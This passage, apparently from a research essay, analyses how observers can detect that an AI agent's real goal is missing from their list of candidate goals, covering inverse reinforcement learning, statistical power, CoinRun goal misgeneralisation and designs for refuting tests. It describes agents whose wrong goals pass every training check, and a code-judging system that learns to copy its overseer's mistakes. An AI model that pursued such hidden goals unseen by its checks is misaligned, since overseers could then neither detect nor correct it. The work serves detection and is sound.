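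Missing skills can produce the same kind of stable error. Whenever the red object is on a ramp that the agent can't climb, the agent will take something else. Evaluators can measure the skill separately by giving the agent another reason to climb the ramp. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for language models by testing their capabilities on small subtasks, so that poor planning isn't mistaken for a lack of interest in the goal. The method assumes that small subtasks require less goal-directedness than the full task, which may be wrong if a model finds the larger task more motivating. The study measured only how fully models pursued a goal given in the prompt, so it provides evidence of competence but doesn't test for goals of the models' own.

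### Information and options that the observers misjudged

Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who knows it is closed, and assumes the person knows too, would conclude that the person wanted a walk. Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The person may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. Telling the person that the drug is ineffective would help to separate these explanations, because only someone who had believed in it would have a reason to stop.

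The agent may also know something that the observers did not record. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, an observer using the usual methods will conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time.

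Benac and colleagues estimate how much unrecorded information it would take to make the experts' actions look close to optimal. They first fit a single reward function to all the recorded behaviour. They then freeze it and add a separate correction to the rewards for each episode, with a penalty that keeps the corrections small. The average size of the corrections indicates how much information may be missing.

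One test used simulated journeys in which a hidden variable determined whether the agent turned left or right at a certain point. Near that point, the shared reward function predicted 67.9% of actions correctly, and the corrections raised this to 99.6%. The average correction was 1.2 with one hidden choice and 2.7 with two independent ones. In records of intensive care patients with low blood pressure, the average correction was 13.7 when the model was given only the time of each decision and 5.6 when it was given all the recorded clinical variables.

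However, the method cannot tell missing information from a missing goal. The corrections change the rewards, so a doctor who knew something extra looks the same as a doctor who wanted something else. Benac and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the experts are near-optimal and share a reward function. That assumption is reasonable for trained clinicians, but not for a system whose goal is in doubt. Observers of such a system can instead give it only the information they record and see whether the misfit disappears.

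Mistakes about the available options have similar effects. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The error is in the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, which sums over all the options the robot assumes the person had.

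If the person chooses something missing from the robot's list of options, the robot can tell that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on a safe default. Cases where the choice is on the robot's list are harder. In their simulations on small grids, the median loss from a wrong list was zero, but some errors caused very large losses. The worst occurred when the person and the robot each had options that the other lacked, and the best option was only on the robot's list. In the most extreme case, the person's choice looks like the worst possible one for their true reward, and the robot infers the opposite of what they want.

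In the four-object room, the red object might have been behind glass in the 22 layouts where "red" failed. If it was unavailable, "red" predicts a random choice among the other three objects, or about 7 repeats in 22. The probability of fifteen or more repeats would then be about 0.0009, so the glass alone would not make "red" fit the choices. The observers can also test this explanation directly by removing the glass.

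### A goal that changes, or no goal at all

An agent that wanted the red object for the first 20 trials and the largest one for the last 20 would match "red" about 18 times in 40, the number in the record, provided that the two were always different objects. Splitting the record by time would reveal the change, because about 17 of the matches would fall in the first half and only 1 in the second. An agent that wanted the object nearest the door throughout would have about 9 matches in each half if the observers had mixed the layouts evenly. Observers who test for a change of goal should allow only a few changes, because a hypothesis with many changes, like a mixture of goals, is hard to reject.

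*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) shows that a change of goal can make an agent look as if it had no goal. The paper compares two explanations of how a system moves around a grid. One is that the system is an agent, which heads for one of four coloured balloons and sometimes errs. The other is that it is a device, which follows a rule that picks its next move from its last move and what is in front of it. Each explanation has a prior probability of one half, and Bayes' rule gives the posteriors.

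Orseau and colleagues' method classified a system that ran in circles as a device and one that went straight to a balloon as an agent. A simple rule for turning predicted the moves of a wall-following system better than any of the four goals did, although the system looked as if it wanted to avoid walls. Another system headed for one balloon and then switched to another. When the agent had to keep one goal, the device explanation was about 10¹² times as probable as the agent explanation. Allowing occasional switches made the agent explanation about 7 × 10¹⁴ times as probable as the device explanation.

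Like any ranking, Orseau and colleagues' comparison can favor an explanation that fits poorly. It gave a probability of 0.92 that a system moving at random for 100 steps was a device, although both explanations predicted the moves slightly worse than guessing at random among the four directions. Because the agents on the list have only four goals, a system that heads somewhere else may also be classified as a device. A high probability of "device" can therefore mean that the system has no goal or that its goal is missing from the list. MacDermott and colleagues reduce this risk by searching a whole class of utility functions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds.

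Changing the consequences of the system's actions is a more direct test. *Discovering Agents* (2022) argues that a system counts as trying to influence an outcome only if it would adapt its behaviour to such changes. If the observers block the usual route to the object nearest the door with a wall, an agent that wants the object will look for another way, while a device that just turns left at walls will turn left at this one, whether or not that leads to the object. The observers can use this test without knowing the goal, as long as they can recognise that the system keeps reaching the same result by different means.

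### How much a small error can distort the inferred goal

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct model of choice can still lead to a badly wrong goal. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. For any model of choice in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, such as the Boltzmann rule, some reward functions produce almost the same behaviour even though they are almost as far apart as the scale allows.

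Suppose that, of the four objects, one agent gives the red one a reward of 0.01, another gives it −0.01, and both give the other three 0. With β = 2.83, the first agent picks the red object 25.5% of the time and the second 24.5%. Their goals are opposite, but it would take tens of thousands of trials to tell them apart reliably. A slight error in the choice model could easily lead us to infer one goal when the agent has the other.

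Misjudging how much an agent values the future can do similar damage. Many models multiply rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. If we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state, the agent's behaviour stays the same because the additions cancel along its path. With a slightly different discount factor γ′, the additions leave a remainder of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) at each step. Since Φ can be as large as we like, this remainder can outweigh the original reward. Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest error in γ can lead to a distance of at least 0.5, which they consider very large. They prove the same for errors about how actions change the environment.

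A wrong β, by contrast, only changes the scale of the inferred reward. It can still make the true goal fail a predictive check, where the scale is fixed in advance.

Skalse and Abate reached a milder conclusion earlier, in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023). They described the Boltzmann model as robust to at least moderate misspecification and the assumption of perfect rationality as highly sensitive to it. They only considered whether two reward functions were equivalent, so they could not distinguish small errors from large ones. They had already found that none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor.

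These are worst-case results over very large sets of reward functions. A short list of goals with clearly different rewards excludes many of the damaging pairs, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set might avoid some of their negative results. But they add that the restricted set must then contain the true reward, and observers looking for a missing goal cannot assume that it does.

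The theorems also show that a small misfit doesn't guarantee a nearly correct goal. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a few errors about how the work leads to it might do worse. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions that depend most closely on the goal, such as what the person does on the last day.

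### When any planner is allowed

The tests so far change one assumption at a time and keep the others reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that restriction in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a planner as any function p that turns a reward function R into a policy π, a complete rule for how to act. An observer sees the policy and tries to find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

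For every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that makes the two compatible, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. For example, an agent that goes to the object nearest the door might have the red object as its goal, or no goal at all, and have a planner that sends it to the object nearest the door regardless.

Two other splits show how little the behaviour constrains the goal. The agent could be perfectly rational, with a reward function that gives 1 point for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else. Or it could have the negative of that reward function and always choose the action with the lowest reward. In general, if a planner p and a reward function R explain the behaviour, then so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward function before applying p.

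More observations don't solve the problem, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observers know the agent's whole policy. They also argue that a preference for simple explanations does not help. A reward function and its negative are about equally complex, since switching between them takes only a few symbols of code. Degenerate splits, such as the planner that ignores its reward function, are nearly as simple as the simplest possible explanation of the behaviour.

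They also conjecture that a reasonable account of human goals and biases would be more complex than these degenerate splits. But such an account might still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, just as complicated laws of physics might be the shortest description of events. Even then, the problem of the reversed goal would remain.

No goal can be refuted unless something constrains the planner. Whenever "red" fails a check, someone can propose a planner that explains the failure. Without a constraint, every candidate goal would fit any behavior, so the candidate set would never appear incomplete.

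The usual reply is to use independent evidence of the agent's competence to limit what its planner could be. An agent that reliably fetches a named object on request doesn't have a planner that sends it to the door regardless of its goal. The defenders of "red" could respond that the agent plans well when it follows instructions and badly when it pursues its own goals. No further behaviour could refute this, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to behaviour under instructions too, so the observers have to assume that the agent plans in much the same way in both cases.

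Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions* and accept that they are necessary. People must share some of them, since their judgements of one another's goals and mistakes often agree. Assuming equal competence is fairly safe when the instructed and uninstructed trials use the same rooms and require the same movements, but riskier when the tasks differ.

Researchers can also constrain the planner with more realistic models. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes work that adds known biases by hand from work that learns the choice model from data. Learning the model still requires assumptions, such as that the agent does not deviate too far from the Boltzmann rule. A very flexible model can hide a missing goal, just as a free β can.

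### Persistent anomalies

Most checks produce a few misses, and many disappear on a second look. A *persistent anomaly* is a set of misses that recur, share a pattern, and remain after the observers have repaired the other assumptions in the bundle. For example, about 15 of the door-seeking agent's 22 misses would recur, and nearly all of those would be choices of the object nearest the door. They would remain after the observers had removed the glass, mirrored the layouts and confirmed that the agent could fetch the red object when told to.

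Two cases from astronomy show that a persistent anomaly can have more than one kind of cause. After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers found that it strayed from the orbit they had calculated using Newton's theory. Some suspected that the law of gravity was different at great distances. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams assumed the law was correct and independently calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviations. In 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of where Le Verrier had predicted, which showed that the anomaly came from a planet missing from the list and not from an error in the theory.

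In 1859, Le Verrier reported another anomaly. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Later measurements put the excess at about 43 arcseconds per century. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and astronomers looked for a planet they called Vulcan but never confirmed one. In 1915, Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for the extra shift without a new planet.

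Both anomalies were small, regular deviations that remained after astronomers had accounted for all the known planets. The deviations alone didn't show whether there was an undiscovered planet or astronomers needed a new theory. Astronomers could tell the cases apart because an undiscovered planet should be visible through a telescope, and they found Neptune but not Vulcan.

Observers of an agent can apply the same standard to each repair. If they explain the misses of "red" by an obstacle, they should be able to find it, and the agent should take the red object once the obstacle is gone. A repair that predicts nothing beyond those misses gives them no reason to keep "red". If every repair they can think of fails this test, a missing goal becomes more likely, but they may still have overlooked another fault in the bundle. Even after the searches for Vulcan had failed, Hugo von Seeliger proposed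 in 1906 that dust near the sun caused Mercury's extra shift, and a better theory did not appear until 1915.

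## How sensitive the checks are when every candidate fits the training data

"Red" failed its check on the 40 varied trials, but it passed on the training trials and would have been just as likely to pass on 40,000 of them. The check's sensitivity depends on how many distinguishing situations the record contains, meaning situations in which the true goal calls for behaviour that no candidate predicts.

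### When a test does no better than chance

Suppose a candidate goal and the true goal give every choice the same probability in every situation from the training distribution. Any record that observers collect there is then equally probable under both goals. Whether a test raises the alarm depends only on the record, so the probability of an alarm is also the same under both. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the test detects the missing goal at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the agent and raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

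This holds for any sample size and any diagnostic, including the betting test. Odds that are fair under "red" are also fair under the true goal, so the gambler's chance of ever reaching 100 stays at 1% or less. Holding out data does not help either. Moran and colleagues assume that held-out data come from the same population as the rest, and they call a model correct if its predictions match or approach the distribution of the observations. On the training trials, "red" is correct in that sense.

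A single candidate that matches the true goal in training keeps the checks' power this low for the whole set. The unvisited branches in the two-player games and the cup that avoided the laptop by accident were earlier examples of this problem.

### A few distinguishing trials

Often the two goals coincide in almost every trial. Let q be the share of trials that distinguish them. In these trials, suppose one object is nearest the door and a different object is red, largest and nearest to the agent. In all other trials, one object has all four properties. The three candidates ("red", "largest" and "nearest to the agent") therefore always agree, so testing "red" tests all three.

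The total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of choice probabilities are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ × Σ |p(a) − p′(a)|.

In a distinguishing trial, "red" assigns probability 0.85 to the red object and 0.05 to the object nearest the door, and the true goal assigns the reverse. The distance between the two predictions is ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. In every other trial it is 0, so the average per trial is 0.8q.

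This distance limits the power of any test. A computer could simulate an agent that wants the red object alongside one that wants the object nearest the door, and use the same random numbers for both. They would make the same choice in every ordinary trial and different choices in 80% of the distinguishing ones. Over n trials, the probability that their records differ anywhere is at most n × 0.8q. A test can give different results for the two agents only if their records differ, so

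power ≤ α + n × 0.8q.

With q = 0.001, n = 100 and α = 0.05, the power is at most 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13, so even the best possible test would miss the wrong goal at least 87% of the time. A power of 80% is possible only if n is at least 0.94/q, which is 940 trials here. At about 1,190 trials, the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the power.

### Why a pooled count needs so many trials

The bound is only a minimum, and the simplest check needs far more data. If the observers count matches with "red" over the whole record, they expect a match rate of 0.85, while the agent's actual rate is 0.85 − 0.8q. For 80% power in a one-sided test at α = 0.05, the expected shortfall has to be about 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 standard deviations. When q is small, this gives

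n ≈ 2.49² × 0.85 × 0.15 / (0.8q)² ≈ 1.23/q².

Getting at least one distinguishing trial is much easier. The probability of getting none in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q.

| Share of distinguishing trials (q) | Trials to meet one with 95% probability | Trials for 80% power, counting matches in distinguishing trials only | Trials for 80% power, counting all matches |
|---|---|---|---|
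| 0.1 | 30 | 34 | 123 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 340 | 12,300 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 3,400 | 1.23 million |

(At q = 0.1 the approximation is slightly too low. Allowing for the agent's more variable match count raises 123 to about 139.)

In the 12,300 trials at q = 0.01, "red" predicts 10,455 matches with a standard deviation of about 40. The 123 distinguishing trials lower the agent's count by about 98, just enough for the check to detect. But in those 123 trials alone, "red" predicts about 105 matches and the agent produces about 6. The pooled count combines this difference with the random slips from more than 12,000 trials in which the two goals agree.

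If the observers could set those trials aside, two distinguishing trials would usually be enough. Two misses in two trials reject "red" at the 5% level, and the real agent misses both with probability 0.90. The third column of the table accounts for the chance of getting fewer than two distinguishing trials.

The observers don't know which trials are the distinguishing ones, because that depends on a goal nobody has named. The repeat test, which reruns the misses, can pick them out. Suppose q = 0.001 and the observers run 3,000 different layouts. The agent misses the red object in about 450, nearly always by accident. The observers rerun each missed layout up to three times and drop it as soon as the agent picks a different object. They raise the alarm if the agent makes the same wrong choice all four times in any layout.

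Under "red", this happens in a given layout with probability 3 × 0.05⁴, so the false-alarm rate over 3,000 layouts is about 5.5%. In a distinguishing layout, the real agent picks the object nearest the door four times running with probability 0.85⁴, or 0.52. With three such layouts on average, the power is about 80%. The reruns add about 480 trials, so the whole procedure takes about 3,500 instead of 1.23 million. The observers would still have to rule out a stable bias.

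### Longer lists and more flexible ones

Adding candidates makes an alarm less likely, by an amount that depends on the kind of candidates added. Suppose the record contains ten distinguishing trials, every candidate is unrelated to the true goal, and the agent's choice matches any given candidate by luck a quarter of the time. If a candidate needs at least seven matches to pass its check, about one in 285 will pass. The chance that at least one passes is about 1% with three candidates and 97% with 1,000, so with 1,000 the observers would raise the alarm only about 3% of the time.

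Ten more trials would fix this. A candidate would then need 14 matches in 20 to pass. Only about one in 34,000 would do that by luck, so the chance that any of the 1,000 passes would fall back to about 3%. The check can therefore still work with a long list of definite goals.

A flexible set is different because the number of ways it can fit grows as fast as the record. One example is the set of all reward functions that can favour any object in any layout, as a large neural network might. There are about a million ways to assign a favourite to each of ten layouts, and about a trillion for twenty. If each layout appears only once, one of these assignments always matches the agent's choices exactly, so no record can make the set fail. In a sense the checks are right to raise no alarm, since the set includes a rule that behaves like the true goal in every layout observed so far. But for each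 possible choice in the next layout, the set also includes a rule that fits the record and predicts that choice.

### No test is sensitive to everything

Statisticians have designed omnibus tests for cases in which nobody knows what form a misfit will take. Behaviour can depart from a hypothesis in countless directions. For example, the agent might miss the red object more often when it is far away, when the door is open, or when two objects stand close together. *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (Janssen, 2000) proves that any test, including an omnibus test, has high power in only a finite number of these directions, and that its power is nearly flat for misfits of the same size in the others. Choosing a test fixes the favoured directions in advance, even if the observers don't realise it.

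Checking more diagnostics at once can require more trials. Suppose the observers combine ten independent diagnostics with equal weight in a chi-squared test, and the missing goal affects only one of them. For 80% power, they need about twice as many trials as they would to test that diagnostic alone. With 100 diagnostics, they need about five times as many.

Janssen's theorem concerns misfits that are small relative to the amount of data. With enough data, many omnibus tests will detect any fixed misfit that appears in the record. But choosing a diagnostic still involves some guessing about what the missing goal might be, and a bad guess can greatly increase the data needed when situations that distinguish that goal from the candidates are rare.

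### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. They trained a neural network on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. When they moved the coin to random places, the network still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

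An observer whose only candidate was "reach the coin" would have found nothing wrong during training. The levels varied in many ways, but the coin was always at the end of the level, so q was 0. A predictive check on another 100,000 levels of the same kind would also have passed.

The researchers then trained agents with randomly placed coins in different shares of the training levels. With a share of just 2%, agents were much less likely to skip the coin and run to the end, and larger shares reduced the failure further. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an earlier account by two of the researchers, jbkjr and Langosco (2021), includes a plot of these results. A commenter, adamShimi, took the plot to show that random coins in 2% of levels had cut the goal failures to a third, and noted that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose.

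The coins didn't have to appear everywhere in training for the agent to learn to go for them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level went for the coin wherever it was in the test levels.

These results matter for detection because random coins both let observers see the wrong goal and let training correct it. At q = 0.02, observers need about 150 levels for a 95% chance of encountering at least one random coin, but by the end of training at that q, the agent mostly pursues the coin. The agent that learned the wrong goal most firmly was trained on levels that contained no evidence of it. If training tends to remove the wrong goals it can expose, those that survive will tend to have a small q.

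The tendency has exceptions. In another experiment, agents learned to find cheese in a maze. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and varied the region's size between agents. The agents relied on the location unless the region was quite large, even though the cheese was not always in the corner itself. The training record therefore contained situations that distinguished seeking the cheese from going to the corner, and a sufficiently sensitive check could have found them.

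A pooled success rate can be misleading even outside the training distribution. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on preventing this failure, reports that a standard agent trained with the coin at the right end got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because it often ran into the coin on the way, so an agent can score nearly as well without seeking the coin. By the calculation used for the four objects, reliably detecting the 3.63-percentage-point difference would take more than 1,000 levels, even if the observers knew the baseline's exact rate. The difference would still not show that the agent wanted the coin, since it may just have been better at avoiding lava and monsters. Seeing the agent run past a coin within easy reach is much better evidence about whether it wants the coin.

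The levels with randomly placed coins ruled out "reach the coin", but the agent might still have wanted to go right or to reach the wall at the end. To distinguish between these goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. If its chance of stopping there had been above 2.6%, the probability of it going through every time would have been below 5%.

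### What behaviour in one environment implies about another

Observers who cannot create new situations can try to predict the agent's behaviour in them from the training record. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derived exact limits on such predictions. They consider an agent that always chooses what its internal model of the world identifies as best. This model is correct about the effects of every decision in the training environment, and the observers know those effects exactly, so the limits do not come from a shortage of data. At first they also assume that the observers know the agent's goal.

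In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is at a certain level, A always works and B works half the time. Now suppose all patients take another drug that brings their blood pressure to that level. The record doesn't guarantee that the AI will make the expected choice, A, because it may believe that the other 60% of patients would respond differently once the drug had changed their blood pressure. Nothing in the training environment tests that belief.

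The lowest advantage that the AI could believe A to have over B is

P(level and success | A) + P(level and failure | B) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4.

The same calculation for B over A gives −0.8, so A's believed advantage could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, and the observers can't rule out either treatment. To rule out B, the first two terms would have to add up to more than 1. In this example neither term can exceed the share of training patients who had that blood pressure, so more than half of the training patients would already need to have had the new condition.

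Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the agent in several environments gives tighter limits. But if the agent learns that part of the environment has changed and nobody specifies how, the record gives no information about its preferences, so the observers cannot rule out any decision.

So far the goal was known. If the AI has internalised some other goal, and the observers assume nothing about how it relates to the one they measure, the limits are again uninformative. Assuming a link between the two goals helps somewhat. Suppose that when a patient is healthy by the measured standard, the AI's own standard agrees at least 90% of the time. The lowest possible advantages are then −0.64 for A and −0.82 for B, instead of −1 for both. This lower limit is 0.9 times a probability, minus 1, so it is always negative and can never rule out a decision by itself.

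When the true goal is missing from the list, the assumed link is the weak point, because observers can measure how often their candidates agree with one another but not how often any of them agrees with an unlisted goal. Bellot and colleagues need the link to hold only in training, not in the new environment. This makes the assumption easier to defend for a system that was rewarded in training for doing well by the measured standard.

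### Training environments that are ambiguous between goals

The argument that shows the limits of the tests also applies to training. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers cannot observe. They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if the same behaviors are optimal for both under every training distribution. Two goals *substantially diverge* if, in some other distribution, every behavior that is optimal for one is very bad for the other.

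Their lemma applies to any training method that may produce any agent that behaves optimally in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one, the method may produce an agent with the wrong goal. The proof constructs an agent that has a correct model of the world and pursues the divergent goal perfectly everywhere. In training, its behaviour is also optimal for the intended goal, so the method may produce it. In the distribution where the goals diverge, the agent remains just as capable but does very badly by the intended standard.

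Friedl and colleagues apply this to a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, with feedback from a human engineer. The system could learn to give the correct answer or the answer that the engineer would give. If the engineer never makes a mistake in training, both goals lead to full marks on every training example. The goals lead to different answers only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to find. An observer whose candidate set contained only "give the correct answer" would see no anomaly, however many training answers they checked. The problem is worse if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, because every system that performs optimally in training then copies the engineer's mistakes.

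The result assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, and that the questions concern the values of those variables. Most importantly, it assumes that the training method does not favor any of the agents that behave optimally in training over the others. Given this last assumption, the lemma is not very surprising, since a method that might produce any of these agents might produce a bad one. The lemma does not establish how likely this is.

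Real training methods are biased towards some goals over others that fit the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong goals when they repeated training with different random seeds. In another maze experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, although colour and shape had identified the target equally well in training. Such biases might favour the intended goal in some cases, but in CoinRun they favoured the wrong one. The developers would need to know the biases in advance to rely on them, and a check on training behaviour cannot reveal them.

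Goals that predict the same optimal behaviour may also be distinguishable by the agent's mistakes, because they can rank the other options differently. Suppose the agent values the object nearest the door at 1, the second nearest at 0.5 and the other two at 0. In the training trials, its best option is still the red object. But with β = 2.83, about two thirds of its errors will go to the object second nearest the door, while "red" predicts one third. A dozen errors would usually be enough to show the difference, and the agent would make that many in about 50 training trials. A more reliable agent would make fewer errors, so the observers would need more trials.

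Developers can also add situations in which the goals require different behaviour. This removes the ambiguity between those goals but perhaps not between others, as the permeable wall showed. The theorem covers only feedback on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside a system, to provide another kind of feedback. Such evidence can conflict with behaviour. The CoinRun agent's network had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, yet the agent kept going right.

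## Choosing test situations that could refute every candidate

Observers who can create new situations don't have to wait for a rare distinguishing trial. They can arrange the objects so that an agent with an unlisted goal will probably do something no candidate predicts. Most methods for choosing experiments are designed to find the best candidate on the list, so they lead to different layouts.

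### Ranking designs and refuting designs

A *ranking design* puts the agent in situations where the candidates disagree. If the red object, the largest object and the object nearest the agent are three different objects, each candidate predicts a different choice, and whichever of the three the agent picks supports one candidate over the others.

A *refuting design* puts the agent in situations where all the candidates predict the same choice but other features have changed since training. For example, one object is still red, largest and nearest to the agent, so all three candidates predict that the agent will choose it. However, a different object is now nearest to the door. If the agent doesn't choose the predicted object, that counts equally against all three candidates.

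The usual measure of an experiment's value is its expected information gain, the average amount by which the result will reduce uncertainty about which candidate is right. For a layout in which goal g gives choice a the probability P(a | g), it is

EIG = Σ P(g) × P(a | g) × log₂(P(a | g) / P(a)),

where the sum runs over all goals and choices, and P(a) is the average of P(a | g) over the candidates. With equal priors, the ranking layout has an expected gain of 0.94 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify one of three goals. In the refuting layout, P(a | g) equals P(a) for every goal, so every logarithm is zero and so is the expected gain. An observer who maximised information gain would never choose this layout.

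Ranking layouts can also refute candidates, as the 40 varied trials did, but less directly. Suppose the missing goal is equally likely to favour any of the four objects. The chance that it favours an object no candidate predicts is one in four in a ranking layout, compared with three in four in a refuting layout. If the agent does pick the object no candidate predicts in a ranking layout, the posterior doesn't change, because that choice has the same 5% probability under all three candidates.

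### What established experimental design optimises

In *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, Box and Hill (1967) proposed a sequential procedure for choosing among several mathematical models of the same process. According to *Design of follow up experiments for improving model discrimination and parameter estimation*, they based their criterion on Shannon information, the quantity that expected information gain measures.

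T-optimality, which Atkinson and Fedorov introduced in 1975, comes closer to a test of fit. According to *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009), it selects the design that makes the sum of squares for a lack-of-fit test large. But the lack of fit is relative to a named rival. *Optimal discrimination designs for semi-parametric models* (2016) explains that the method assumes one known model and tests it against a specified alternative with unknown parameters. Applied to goals, it would find layouts where "red" fits badly if "largest" is true. If both goals predict the same choice in a layout, there is no lack of fit to maximise.

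*Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) explicitly states the assumption behind such methods, which is that one of the competing models is correct. Experimenters place the next observation where the models' predictions differ most, so the result should lie close to the correct model's prediction and count against the others. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) still gives essentially the same advice.

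Statisticians have also designed experiments to reveal when a model is inadequate. *Optimal designs which are efficient for lack of fit tests* describes a compromise between testing a model and estimating its parameters. The experimenter first keeps only designs that achieve at least a chosen fraction of the best possible efficiency for a lack-of-fit test. She then picks the one that would be best for estimation if the model were true, and uses the data for estimation only if the test does not reject the model. Observers of an agent could likewise reserve some trials for layouts that could refute every candidate goal, and rank the candidates only if these trials do not rule out the whole set.

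To use these designs, the experimenter still needs some idea of how the model might fail. *MOODE* (2024), a software package for designing experiments, can produce designs that test for lack of fit due to "potential terms", which the experimenter suspects might belong in the model. If the observers listed distance from the door as a potential term, such a design would vary that distance.

### Experimental design when every model is wrong

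Using a wrong model to choose experiments can be worse than just fitting it to data, because the model also determines which data the experimenter collects. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) notes that an adaptive method occasionally gets stuck repeating similar experiments and produces a poor dataset, because it ignores the possibility that the model is wrong.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats experimental design as a game. An adversary alters the experimenter's model, up to a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence, to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The experimenter chooses the design that is most informative in this worst case. She also learns more cautiously, by raising each likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule.

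This protects against a model that is slightly wrong, but a missing goal can be too far from the candidates to be covered. In the ranking layout, an adversary with a divergence budget of 0.86 can make the agent's choices independent of its goal, so they carry no information about it. If the true goal favours the fourth object, its divergence from each candidate is 2.27. A budget large enough to include the true goal would therefore make the layout worthless by this measure.

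In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) try to make a wrong model predict as well as possible. They show that its error depends partly on how closely the training situations resemble those in which people will use the model, and partly on whether errors in fitting add to the model's existing bias or offset it. Their method for choosing data accounts for both factors and for information gain, and it performed better than methods that selected only informative or only representative data. However, a model that predicts better on average may still have the wrong goal. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) deals with outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, which for an agent would be closer to a wrong β than to a missing goal.

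*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) comes closest to a method for choosing tests that could refute every candidate. It separates three aims, each with its own measure. Expected information gain favours experiments that use data efficiently. A generalised version favours experiments whose results hold up when the model is somewhat wrong. Expected discriminatory information favours experiments that would detect the model's failures.

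### The joint-prediction test

A *joint prediction* is behaviour that every candidate predicts in a given situation. In the refuting layout, "red", "largest" and "nearest to the agent" each predict that the agent will choose the same object with a probability of 0.85. If any of them were the true goal, the agent would pass over that object three times in a row with a probability of 0.15³, or 0.0034. An agent that wants the object nearest to the door passes over it 95% of the time, so there is a 0.86 probability that it would do so in all three trials and reveal that its goal is missing from the list.

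The test can also refute mixtures of the candidates, including one that passed the match-count check on the 40 varied trials. In this test all three goals favour the same object, so every mixture gives it a probability of 0.85. The same is true of an agent that values redness, size and nearness together, if its weights sum to 1.

A low β could still explain the refusals. At β = 0.90, the value fitted to "red" earlier, three refusals in a row would occur about 17% of the time. To check for this, the observers can mix in control trials where the shared object is also nearest to the door. Suppose they run four trials of each kind, and the agent picks the shared object in all four control trials and none of the others. If the door made no difference, four picks in eight trials would all fall in the control trials only one time in 70, whatever β is.

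Some candidate sets don't allow a single joint prediction. For example, no object can satisfy both "largest" and "smallest". In that case, the observers can divide the list into groups of compatible goals and test each group separately. They reject the set only if every group fails.

### Varying features without suspecting the door

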